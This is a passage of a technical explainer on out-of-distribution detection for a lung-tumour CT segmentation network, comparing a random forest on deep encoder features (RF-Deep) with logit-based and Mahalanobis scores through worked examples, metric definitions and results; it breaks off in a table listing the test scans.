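# Random forests on deep features for out-of-distribution detection, compared with logit-based scores

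## What is a post-hoc out-of-distribution detector, and how do the logit-based ones work?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. For example, a neural network that outlines lung tumours on CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) learns from scans of patients who have lung tumours. In a hospital, it may also receive an abdominal scan by mistake, or a scan of a patient whose chest disease resembles a tumour. A post-hoc out-of-distribution detector is a second, usually much smaller program that engineers attach to the trained network to flag such scans without changing the network.

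The network's output alone gives little warning that a scan is out of distribution. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) ran a lung-tumour network on scans of other conditions. It left blank only 10.1% of the scans showing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, and 32.2% of the scans showing kidney cancer, and it outlined at least one "tumour" on each of the rest. In an earlier paper, *Quantifying uncertainty in lung cancer segmentation with foundation models* (2024), Rangnekar, Nadkarni and colleagues compared four networks that were similarly accurate on real lung tumours. Three of the four outlined a tumour inside a patient's mouth, and on an embolism scan one of them placed a false detection on the table.

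The network's design is part of the cause. It can label each point in the scan "tumour" or "background", but not "unfamiliar". The probability it gives its chosen label does not reliably show that the input is unfamiliar either. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the classifier gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

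### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same kind of source as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different kind. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition, which even the field's founding papers lacked. Roughly, a distribution over pairs of inputs and labels is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for a collection of labelled animals because that picture with the label "car" would not occur there. In practice, researchers rarely measure these probabilities and instead classify whole datasets as ID or OOD. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan count CT scans of lung cancer patients as ID, and scans that differ in disease or body part as OOD.

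Data can differ from the training set in appearance or in content. A covariate shift changes the appearance but leaves the correct label intact. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry dog, which is still a dog. A semantic shift changes the content so that the correct answer is not one the network can give. For the lung network, using a scanner from another manufacturer produces a covariate shift, since the tumour is still there to outline, while an embolism produces a semantic shift.

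This division is harder to apply to medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, uses a network that separates healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's disease on one type of MRI scan. CT scans of the same people carry the same labels, so strictly speaking the switch to CT is only a covariate shift. But CT shows the relevant loss of brain tissue less clearly, and the network can't be expected to work well on it, so Gutbrod and colleagues classed those scans as OOD. They also disagree with Zhang and colleagues about milder changes of appearance. Zhang and colleagues want a detector to accept the blurry dog. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that medical training sets are often too small for a network to generalise well, so flagging a changed appearance can be more useful than tolerating it. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan favour tolerance for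 the lung network, because they consider detectors that flag every deviation from the training data too sensitive for practical use.

Near-OOD data resemble the training data. For the lung network, near-OOD data are chest scans showing other diseases. Far-OOD data clearly differ from the training data. In this case, they are scans of another part of the body.

### What "post-hoc" allows

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers from the layer before into a new list of numbers. The outputs of the inner layers are called features. The last layer produces the logits, one raw score per class, and the network's prediction is the class with the largest logit. A detector can use either the features or the logits.

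Post-hoc detection methods use a trained network without changing it, whereas training-based methods change how the network learns. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) uses "post-hoc" more strictly, only for methods that need neither retraining nor samples of OOD data. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's detector, RF-Deep, is post-hoc only in the looser sense. It leaves the network's weights frozen, but its random forest (many decision trees whose outputs are averaged) learns from labelled ID and OOD scans, as few as 20 of each.

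Training on labelled outliers is called outlier exposure. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced the term in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, where they fine-tuned the classifier itself to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes whenever it received an outlier. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, this cut false alarms from 34.9% to 9.5% at a setting that caught 95% of the outliers. Their training and test outliers came from separate datasets, which is important because OOD detection becomes ordinary supervised classification, a much easier task, if the two sets share categories. Zhang and colleagues, who warn of this problem, found it in the first version of their own benchmark. The same caution applies to RF-Deep whenever its forest trains and tests on one kind of outlier.

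### Three scores from the logits

Nearly every detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score $S(x)$ condenses an input $x$ into one number, and the detector flags the input if that number reaches the threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ as OOD if } S(x) \ge \lambda .$$

Here a higher score means "more anomalous"; many papers use the opposite sign. Choosing $\lambda$ requires only ID data. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, set it so that the detector accepts a high fraction of ID inputs. A clinic willing to review 5% of its good scans by hand would set $\lambda$ so that 95% of good scans score below it.

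The oldest of the standard scores is the maximum softmax probability, or MaxSoftmax. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one, and the score is the largest of these with its sign reversed:

$$S_{\text{MaxSoftmax}}(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}} .$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for others to beat. A detector only needs to rank inputs by this probability, and the ranking is much more reliable than the probability itself. In the experiment where pure noise received a probability of 91%, a randomly chosen noise image scored as more anomalous than a randomly chosen digit about 90% of the time, because real digits usually received even higher probabilities.

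An early refinement, ODIN, keeps the softmax but first divides the logits by a constant. It also changes the input slightly to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, reported that ODIN lowered the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of image datasets. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan left ODIN out of their comparison on the grounds that its settings need calibration data that hospitals often lack.

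MaxLogit skips the softmax and takes the largest logit directly:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = -\max_k z_k .$$

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit as its score, for networks with hundreds of classes. A network that must distinguish many similar breeds of dog may split its probability among several of them. MaxSoftmax is then low for an ordinary dog, and the detector raises a false alarm. The largest logit does not shrink when another class also scores well. The benefit depended heavily on the number of classes. On Places365, with 365 kinds of scene, MaxLogit raised the average chance of ranking an outlier above a familiar image from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes, the increase was only from 90.08% to 90.22%. A tumour network has two classes, so this argument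 for MaxLogit does not apply to it.

A different argument does, and it also motivates the third score. The energy score of Liu and colleagues combines all the logits without normalising them:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} .$$

(Their general formula includes a temperature $T$, here equal to 1.) The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax, so the two scores have a simple relation:

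$$\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_k z_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$. For familiar inputs the energy tends to be low and the largest logit tends to be high. Adding them lets the two signals cancel, and what survives in the softmax is only the pattern of differences between logits. Their overall level drops out.

Two invented outputs of a tumour network illustrate this. The network produces two logits for each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel.

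| | Voxel A | Voxel B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour logit | 6 | 2 |
| Background logit | 2 | −2 |
| Softmax probability of tumour | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| MaxLogit score | −6 | −2 |
| Energy score | −6.018 | −2.018 |

In both voxels the tumour logit exceeds the background logit by 4, so the softmax probability is $1/(1+e^{-4}) = 0.982$ and MaxSoftmax gives them the same score. MaxLogit and energy both score voxel B as four units more anomalous. Liu and colleagues found a similar pair in real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave an in-distribution photograph a maximum probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

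Liu and colleagues give a reason why the level of the logits could indicate how familiar an input is. They argue that training lowers the energy of the training data, because the usual loss rewards a high logit for the correct class. The argument is suggestive but incomplete, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves that loss unchanged. The loss alone therefore does not determine the level of the logits, and the claim depends on how trained networks behave in practice.

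The evidence on which score to prefer is mixed. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree that the softmax discards the size of the logits. But they find that with CLIP, a model trained on paired images and text, the softmax score generally separates ID from OOD images better than the largest logit does, because its denominator includes the other classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe MaxSoftmax as still highly competitive on recent benchmarks, but they object to the whole family of logit-based scores because logits measure uncertainty about which known class fits, not whether the input is OOD. All three scores remain standard baselines in 2026. They take little compute and, as *CORE* (2026) notes of the family, need no training data.

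### From millions of voxels to one score per scan

The formulas so far use one set of logits per image. A segmentation network produces one set per voxel, so a block of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, the size the lung network processes at a time, has about two million sets. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested MaxLogit on street scenes, they kept a separate score for every pixel to locate the strange object in the picture. A hospital, however, needs a single score for the whole scan to decide whether it belongs in the lung pipeline.

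Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan get it by averaging over the voxels that the network has labelled as tumour. Write $V_+$ for that set of voxels, $|V_+|$ for how many it contains, and $z_1(v)$ and $z_0(v)$ for the tumour and background logits at voxel $v$. Each scan-level score then has the form

$$S(\text{scan}) = -\frac{1}{|V_+|} \sum_{v \in V_+} s(v),$$

where $s(v)$ is the softmax probability of tumour for MaxSoftmax, the tumour logit $z_1(v)$ for MaxLogit, and $\log\left(e^{z_0(v)} + e^{z_1(v)}\right)$ for energy. No maximum over classes appears, because within $V_+$ the tumour logit is already the larger of the two. A scan with three tumour voxels whose tumour logits are 3.0, 2.5 and 0.5 has a mean of 2.0 and so a MaxLogit score of −2.0.

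On real scans, the mean tumour logit fell in the expected order, from 2.63 for lung cancer to 1.42 for pulmonary embolism and 1.09 for kidney cancer. However, the ranges for individual scans overlap considerably.

The background, which is nearly the entire scan, contributes nothing to this average. The number of tumour voxels also cancels out, so regions of twenty and twenty thousand voxels get the same score if their average logits are equal. With only two classes, MaxLogit and energy are also nearly the same. At any voxel labelled as tumour, $\log(e^{z_0} + e^{z_1})$ exceeds $z_1$ by at most $\log 2$, about 0.69, and by only 0.018 when the tumour logit leads by 4, as in the table. The two scores should therefore rank scans similarly, and counting them as independent baselines would overstate the variety of the comparison.

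The score is undefined when the network finds no tumour in a scan, because $|V_+|$ is then zero. This happened in nearly a third of the kidney scans but in fewer than 3 of 98 lung cancer scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan suggest treating a blank result as a warning and sending the scan for review.

### Reading AUROC and FPR95

Comparisons between detectors mostly use two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD case scores as more anomalous than a random ID case. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the error rate on one group (ID or OOD) when the threshold classifies 95% of the other group correctly, so lower is better.

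Suppose a detector gives 20 familiar scans the anomaly scores 1, 2, 3, …, 20. Of 20 unfamiliar scans, 18 score above 20, one scores 10.5 and one scores 5.5. Pairing each unfamiliar scan with each familiar one gives 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. The unfamiliar scan scores higher in all 360 pairs that include one of the 18, in ten that include the scan at 10.5 and in five that include the scan at 5.5. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the unfamiliar scan scores higher, here 375/400, or 93.75%.

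The same detector scores can give different FPR95 values, depending on which group the threshold has to get 95% right. If the detector must flag 19 of the 20 unfamiliar scans, the threshold has to drop to 10.5. The ten familiar scans that score 11 to 20 then cause false alarms, and FPR95 is 50%. If the detector must instead accept 19 of the 20 familiar scans, the threshold can sit just above 19. Only the two low-scoring unfamiliar scans are then wrongly accepted, and FPR95 is 10%.

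Papers still differ on which class is positive. Hendrycks and colleagues, in the outlier-exposure paper, treat OOD as positive and report false alarms on ID data when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. Liu and colleagues treat ID as positive and report the OOD inputs mistaken for ID. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does the same. Some papers mix the two conventions. Gutbrod and colleagues call OOD the positive class but measure the error rate when 95% of the ID data are correctly identified. Liang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, describe the false positive rate in words as ID samples mistaken for OOD, but their formula measures OOD samples mistaken for ID.

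The RF-Deep paper has the same problem. Its appendix treats OOD as the positive class, which would make FPR95 the share of lung cancer scans wrongly flagged as OOD. But its metrics section describes FPR95 as the share of OOD scans misclassified as ID. Comparisons between methods within the paper should still hold if FPR95 was computed the same way throughout. Comparing its FPR95 values with those from another paper is riskier.

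AUROC doesn't have this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed. But detectors with similar AUROCs can still differ in ways that matter at the threshold used in practice. When Liu and colleagues replaced MaxSoftmax with energy on a CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 over six outlier datasets fell from 51.04% to 33.01%, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On one of the six, a set of texture images, FPR95 improved even though AUROC fell from 88.50% to 85.22%.

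Neither number reflects how rare outliers are. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan drew 140 outlier scans at a time from larger collections to match their 140 lung cancer test scans. In a hospital, the split will be far from even. If 10 scans in 1,000 are outliers, a detector that catches 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 15% will find nine or ten, but it will also flag about 149 of the other 990 scans. Whether that is acceptable depends on what it costs to review a flagged scan.

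### The alternative: distance between features

The standard detector that uses features instead of logits measures how far an input lies from the training data. Ordinary distance works badly for this because some features vary widely among familiar inputs and others hardly vary at all. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A scan 3 units from the average on the first feature is unusual, while a scan 10 units from the average on the second is typical, even though its ordinary distance is more than three times as large. The Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by the usual spread in that direction, which gives 3 for the first scan and 1 for the second. It also accounts for correlations between features.

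Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into an OOD score. They take the features $f(x)$ of the training inputs, compute the mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, and score a new input by its squared distance from the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = \min_c \, (f(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c).$$

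The Mahalanobis method needs ID training data but no outliers and no retraining. Lee and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with pictures of house numbers as the outliers, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. The plain Mahalanobis score rejected 54.51% of the house numbers, compared with 32.47% for MaxSoftmax and 86.55% for ODIN. Adding a small perturbation to each input and combining the scores from several layers raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96.42%. Because ODIN beat the plain version, this result does not show that features are inherently better than logits. Hendrycks and colleagues also ran into numerical errors when they tried to scale the method to 1,000 classes.

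A lung scan as a whole has no class, so Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan fit a single centre and covariance matrix to the features of their lung cancer scans. Their detector, MD-Deep, scores a scan by its Mahalanobis distance from that centre. RF-Deep uses the same features but replaces the distance with a random forest trained on labelled scans to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution ones.

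## How does a random forest on deep features flag an unfamiliar scan?

A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no tests. In RF-Deep, the examples are blocks of CT scans, and each test compares one deep feature with a threshold. The average over the trees serves as the probability that the scan is out-of-distribution (OOD).

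### How a random forest works

A decision tree starts with all its training examples in one group. It splits the group in two with a test such as "is feature 12 at most 0.55?", then splits each part with another test, and so on. A group it does not split further is called a leaf. A new example follows the tests down to one leaf, and its predicted probability of being OOD is the share of that leaf's training examples that are OOD.

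Training a tree means choosing the tests. A good test leaves mostly one class on each side, and the usual measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, depends only on the fraction $p$ of its examples that are OOD:

$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p).$$

It is 0 when the group contains one class and 0.5 when the two classes are equally common. Suppose a test divides $n$ examples into $n_L$ on the left and $n_R$ on the right. The decrease in impurity is then

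$$\Delta G = G - \frac{n_L}{n}\,G_L - \frac{n_R}{n}\,G_R ,$$

and the algorithm keeps the test with the largest decrease. This is the default in scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier*, the software that RF-Deep uses.

As an example, take ten invented blocks of scan and one feature.

| Class | Value of the feature in each block |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 |
| OOD | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 |

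Before the split, half the blocks are OOD, so the impurity is 0.5. A threshold of 0.55 puts four ID blocks on the left, where the impurity is 0. The other six, one ID and five OOD, go to the right, where it is 2 × 5/6 × 1/6 = 0.278. The decrease is 0.5 − 0.4 × 0 − 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.333. A threshold of 0.95 leaves five ID and three OOD blocks together on the left, and the decrease is only 0.125. No other threshold on this feature gives a larger decrease than 0.55, so the tree would split there first. It could then use another test, on this feature or a different one, to separate the last ID block from the five OOD blocks. If the tree stopped after the first split, it would give any new block with a value above 0.55 an OOD probability of 5/6.

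Single trees are unreliable. Changing a few training examples can change the first test and, with it, every test further down. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf contains one class also fits the noise in its training set. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) addresses these problems by growing many different trees and combining their votes.

Two sources of randomness make the trees differ. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, which the algorithm draws with replacement from the training set until the sample is the same size as that set. Some examples therefore appear several times in a tree's sample, and about a third do not appear at all. The algorithm also considers only a small random subset of the features at each split, which often excludes the feature that would have given the best test.

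Handicapping the trees in this way looks wasteful, but Breiman proved a bound that explains why it can help:

$$PE^* \le \frac{\bar\rho\,(1-s^2)}{s^2}.$$

Here $PE^*$ is the forest's error rate on new data when it has very many trees. The strength $s$ is the average margin by which votes for the right class exceed those for the wrong one, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the mistakes of different trees. With a strength of 0.6, the bound is 36% if the correlation is 0.2 and 18% if it is 0.1. Breiman expected the bound to be loose, so these percentages mean little, but the bound does show that making the trees less alike helps as long as they do not become much weaker. On a set of 208 sonar recordings with 60 features each, the individual trees in Breiman's forest were wrong 31.7% of the time and the forest was wrong 15.9%.

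Breiman also proved that the error rate settles at a limit as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does not cause overfitting. That limit can still be high if the training examples are few or unrepresentative. For RF-Deep, the choice of training scans therefore matters much more than the choice of 1,000 trees.

In Breiman's version, each tree casts one vote, while scikit-learn averages the class proportions in the leaves. The two methods give nearly the same result when most leaves contain a single class, as they do with the default settings.

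### The encoder and its training

RF-Deep takes its features from the encoder of the lung-tumour network. The encoder turns a block of the scan into features, and the network's decoder turns those features into an outline of the tumour.

The encoder, a Swin Transformer, cuts a block of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels into patches of 2 × 2 × 2 voxels. It computes new features for each patch from the other patches in the same small window. It merges neighbouring patches after each stage, so early features describe fine detail and later ones describe larger stretches of anatomy.

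Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained the encoder in two phases. The first, self-supervised pretraining, used 10,432 unlabeled CT scans. Their method, SMIT (self-distilled masked image transformer), hides parts of each scan and trains the encoder to reconstruct the missing intensities. It also uses a "teacher", a second copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the first copy's. The teacher receives the complete scan, and the encoder learns to reproduce the teacher's features from the partly hidden scan, both for the hidden patches and for the block as a whole. The teacher is not used after pretraining.

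An earlier conference paper on RF-Deep, *Random forest-based out-of-distribution detection for robust lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025), used a simpler pretraining method that hid 75% of the patches and trained the encoder only to reconstruct them. The pretraining collection was equally large and covered both cancerous and non-cancerous conditions, so the encoder may have been trained on scans much like the ones RF-Deep later has to flag. In this work, "out of distribution" means different from the data used to train the network to outline tumours, not from the pretraining scans.

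In the second phase, fine-tuning, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan added a decoder with random initial weights. They trained the whole network on 317 scans of non-small cell lung cancer in which radiologists had outlined the tumours. They selected these from a public collection of 422, keeping those whose outlines passed a radiologist's check. After fine-tuning they froze every weight, so adding the OOD detector doesn't change the tumour outlines the network produces.

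### From a scan to 1,488 numbers

The software first resamples a new scan to voxels of one cubic millimetre. It then limits intensities to between −400 and 400 on the Hounsfield scale, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. Healthy lung lies mostly below −400, so much of it becomes a uniform background, and subtle differences in its texture reach neither the network nor the detector.

The network then outlines whatever it classifies as tumour, and RF-Deep places four blocks of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels around the result. It shifts each block by a random amount, so the predicted tumour lies inside the block but not necessarily at the centre. (The conference version used eight blocks centred on the tumour.) On an OOD scan the predicted tumour is usually a mistake, but it still gives RF-Deep a place to examine. Because the blocks are placed around the predicted tumour and always have the same size,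 one detector can handle scans that cover very different lengths of the body.

Although the features are "tumour-anchored", they largely describe the predicted tumour's surroundings. Each block is 12.8 cm wide and contains 2.1 million voxels. A predicted tumour that filled a 2 cm cube would occupy 8,000 of them, or 0.4%. The rest is lung, chest wall, heart or, in a misrouted scan, perhaps liver and kidney.

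As the encoder processes each block, RF-Deep collects features at five points: after the first layer, which embeds the patches, and after each of the four stages. At each point, the features form a three-dimensional grid of positions with a fixed number of channels, where each channel is one feature computed at every position. The table assumes the usual Swin layout, in which the grid halves in each direction from one point to the next.

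| Encoder output | Grid of positions | Channels | Numbers before pooling | Numbers after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | 64 × 64 × 64 | 48 | 12,582,912 | 48 |
| Stage 1 | 32 × 32 × 32 | 96 | 3,145,728 | 96 |
| Stage 2 | 16 × 16 × 16 | 192 | 786,432 | 192 |
| Stage 3 | 8 × 8 × 8 | 384 | 196,608 | 384 |
| Stage 4 | 4 × 4 × 4 | 768 | 49,152 | 768 |
| Total | | | 16,760,832 | 1,488 |

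The last column comes from global average pooling, which replaces each channel with its mean over all grid positions. If a channel responds strongly to a certain texture, its mean shows how much of that texture the block contains but not where. Pooling makes the description fairly insensitive to the random shifts, but it also dilutes small features. In the last stage, a response of 2.1 at four positions and 0.1 at the other sixty averages 0.225, the same as a uniform response of 0.225 across the block.

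### Training the forest on forty scans

Labelling 20 ID and 20 OOD scans for RF-Deep takes little effort. Each scan needs only an ID or OOD label, and nobody has to outline regions because the network supplies them.

During training, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan treat each block as a separate example. Forty scans with four blocks each give a table of 160 rows and 1,488 columns, plus the labels. The forest has 1,000 trees, each at most 20 tests deep. The other settings are scikit-learn's defaults, so each split may choose from 38 features, the square root of 1,488 rounded down. Breiman's rule would have given 11, but in his experiments the number of features made little difference.

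Having nine times as many feature columns as rows is a problem for a classifier because, with enough columns, some will separate the two classes by luck. Suppose that all 1,488 features were pure noise and that each scan had one value per feature. With five ID and five OOD scans, there are 252 ways to arrange the two classes in order of a feature's value, and two of them separate the classes perfectly. About 12 of the 1,488 features would then separate the classes perfectly by chance. With 20 scans of each kind, the chance for any one feature drops to about 1 in 69 billion, which is low enough to rule out perfect separation by luck.

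Features still often separate the classes partially by luck, and many splits in the forest probably reflect this. If only 30 of the 1,488 features were informative, a random choice of 38 would miss all 30 about 46% of the time, and the tree would have to split on whichever noise feature separated the classes best. With 100 informative features, this would happen about 7% of the time. Averaging makes such trees usable because splits on noise vary from one bootstrap sample to the next and tend to cancel, while splits on informative features recur and push the average the same way. Breiman's forest came close to the best achievable accuracy on simulated data with 1,000 weak features, but it had 1,000 training examples.

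The 160 rows also contain less information than their number suggests, because the four blocks from each patient overlap heavily. Each tree in a random forest leaves out about a third of the rows, so one can normally estimate the forest's error by testing each row only on the trees that did not train on it. Breiman found this "out-of-bag" estimate as accurate as a separate test set of the same size. In RF-Deep it would be too optimistic, because a tree that leaves out one block has nearly always trained on another from the same scan. Only about 1.7% of trees leave out all four. A hospital that trained its own forest would have to hold out whole patients to get a reliable estimate, as Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan did in their experiments.

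Neither the paper nor the documentation for Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's released code states how many scans were used to train the forests behind the main accuracy figures. The documentation's example command sets the training size to 20, but for a different experiment, in which the forest has to detect a type of outlier it was not trained on. The size of the test set is a better clue. The lung cancer scans for OOD detection come from a collection of 140 that the network was not trained on. If 98 of them were used for testing, at most 42 were left to train the forest.

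The published error rates fit this reading. For the healthy-pancreas scans, the ends of the confidence intervals for FPR95 include 2.0%, 4.1% and 6.1%, which match 2, 4 and 6 scans out of 98. The pancreas collection has only 82 scans, so the 98 must be lung cancer scans. This also suggests that FPR95 in this paper is the share of lung cancer scans wrongly flagged, although the paper's descriptions of the metric are inconsistent on this point. The main results may therefore come from training on roughly twice as many lung cancer scans as the headline figure of 20. The difference probably doesn't matter, because accuracy stopped improving at about 20 scans of each kind. The conference version used even more for training, with 40% of the patients, or 56 of the 140 with lung cancer.

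### Scoring a new scan

To score a new scan, RF-Deep runs each of its four blocks through all 1,000 trees and averages twice, over trees and then over blocks:

$$S_{\text{RF-Deep}}(\text{scan}) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{r=1}^{4}\left(\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{1000} p_t(f_r)\right).$$

Here $f_r$ is the list of 1,488 numbers for block $r$, and $p_t(f_r)$ is the share of OOD examples in the leaf that the block reaches in tree $t$. If the four blocks of a scan get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the scan's score is their average, 0.70. RF-Deep would flag this scan at a threshold of 0.5, the operating point Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan use when they test the effect of scanner settings. The fourth block alone would have scored below the threshold. Averaging makes the score less dependent on the position of any one block, and it adds little time because the encoder processes four blocks in about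 a quarter of a second.

A hospital should not treat the score as a probability, even though it looks like one. The forest trained on roughly equal numbers of ID and OOD scans, but outliers will be much rarer in practice, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of such scans in a hospital's daily stream would be OOD.

### One forest or several

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan describe two ways to deploy RF-Deep. In the dataset-specific mode, a hospital trains one forest for one expected type of outlier. For example, if its image archive sometimes sent abdominal scans to the lung pipeline by mistake, the hospital would collect 20 such scans and train a forest to separate them from 20 lung cancer scans. In the experiments, each dataset-specific forest was tested on the same type of outlier it was trained on. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan treat these results as an upper bound, because this mode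 assumes that developers know in advance which type of outlier to expect.

In the ensemble mode, the hospital trains several of these forests and averages their scores, so it no longer needs to know which kind of outlier a scan might be. The published ensemble has four forests, trained respectively on scans of pulmonary embolism, chest scans of patients who tested negative for COVID-19, scans of kidney cancer and scans of healthy abdomens.

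When the forests' scores are averaged, low scores from forests trained on other outliers can hide a high score from the relevant one. Suppose an embolism scan scores 0.9 on the embolism forest, 0.6 on the COVID-negative forest, and 0.2 and 0.1 on the two abdominal forests. The average is 0.45, just below a threshold of 0.5, so the scan passes. Taking the highest of the four scores would catch it, but then a false alarm from any one forest would be enough to flag a good scan. Lowering the threshold for the average could also catch it, but would similarly risk more false alarms. In practice, the ensemble was slightly less accurate than the matching single forest on chest scans and equally accurate on abdominal ones.

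### Scans in which the network finds no tumour

RF-Deep places its blocks around predicted tumours, so it cannot place any when the network predicts none. The network predicted no tumour in 10% to 34% of OOD scans, depending on the dataset. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan call such cases rare and say that almost 90% of OOD scans had at least one predicted tumour. That figure fits the embolism scans well but is too high for the abdominal scans.

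They treat a blank result as a warning, so they give every scan that produces one an OOD score of 1.0, the highest possible. One could add this rule to MaxLogit or energy just as easily, so a fair comparison has to treat these scans the same way for every detector.

The rule can raise or lower the AUROC, depending on how good the detector already is. For example, suppose two of 100 lung cancer scans are blank, and either 10 or 34 of 100 OOD scans are. A blank scan from either group outranks every scan in the other group that has a prediction. When the blank scan is a lung cancer scan, this ranking is an error that no threshold can undo. Counting the correctly ranked pairs, with ties as half, gives the following results.

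| AUROC on scans with a predicted tumour | With the rule, 10 of 100 OOD scans blank | With the rule, 34 of 100 OOD scans blank |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.5% | 85.4% |
| 90% | 89.3% | 91.9% |
| 100% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Including blank scans under this rule narrows the gap between good and bad detectors. A weak detector gets credit for blank OOD scans that it might otherwise have missed, while a perfect one can only score lower, because the two blank lung cancer scans now count against it.

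Whether the rule makes sense also depends on where the network is used. It suits a treatment-planning clinic where every patient has a diagnosed tumour. In a screening programme, or at a follow-up visit after successful treatment, a blank outline is often correct, so the rule would flag many patients who have no tumour.

### Running cost

RF-Deep adds little time because the network has to segment the scan anyway. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan timed each step on 50 lung cancer scans with one graphics card and ran the forests on an ordinary processor. Their comparison includes RF-Radiomics, a random forest that replaces deep features with hand-designed measurements of each predicted tumour, such as volume and texture.

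| Step | Seconds per scan |
|---|---|
| Tumour segmentation, needed in any case | 18.39 |
| RF-Deep with one forest | 0.31 |
| RF-Deep with four forests | 0.51 |
| MD-Deep | about 0.28 |
| MaxSoftmax, MaxLogit or energy | 0.50 |
| RF-Radiomics | about 20 to 120 |

One forest adds 1.7% to segmentation time, and four add 2.8%. Most of the 0.31 seconds goes to running the encoder on the four blocks, and the 1,000 trees take only 0.08 seconds. A logit-based score has a simpler formula but takes no less time in this implementation.

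### A post-hoc detector that is also supervised

Unlike detectors such as MD-Deep, which flag a scan for being far from the lung cancer scans, a random forest does not measure distance. In the worked example above, the tree split its blocks at 0.55, with ID values on the left and OOD values on the right. A new block with a value of −40 would be unlike anything in the training set, yet the tree would send it left, into a leaf full of lung cancer blocks, and give it an OOD probability of 0. Trees that split on other features might flag it, but only if their thresholds happened to put it on the OOD side. The forest learns a boundary between two groups of examples, so its score for anything outside both groups depends partly on chance.

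The boundary can also reflect how the scans were acquired rather than the patient's disease. The lung cancer scans and each set of outliers come from separate public collections, which differ in scanners and imaging protocols as well as in disease. Any of these differences that remain in the features help the forest tell the two groups apart during training. The broad pretraining should make the features less sensitive to scanner settings, but it does not guarantee that.

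Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan accept that RF-Deep needs labelled outliers, for practical reasons. Hospitals can often predict errors, such as scans of the wrong body part. Detectors without outlier examples had trouble with other diseases in the same body part, and 20 examples are not hard to collect. They present RF-Deep as a targeted safety filter for failures a hospital can anticipate, and do not claim that it detects every kind of shift.

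## How far did the forest outperform logit-based scores on lung CT scans?

RF-Deep ranked scans more accurately than MaxSoftmax, MaxLogit and energy on all four groups of outliers that Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested. Its AUROC was 7 points higher than MaxLogit's on pulmonary embolism scans and 4 points higher on chest scans of patients who tested negative for COVID-19. But the comparison favoured RF-Deep, because it trained on labelled examples of the outliers it had to detect, while the logit-based scores used no OOD examples.

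### The test scans

All the scans came from public collections.

| Group | Collection | Scans | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | NSCLC Radiogenomics | 140 | ID |
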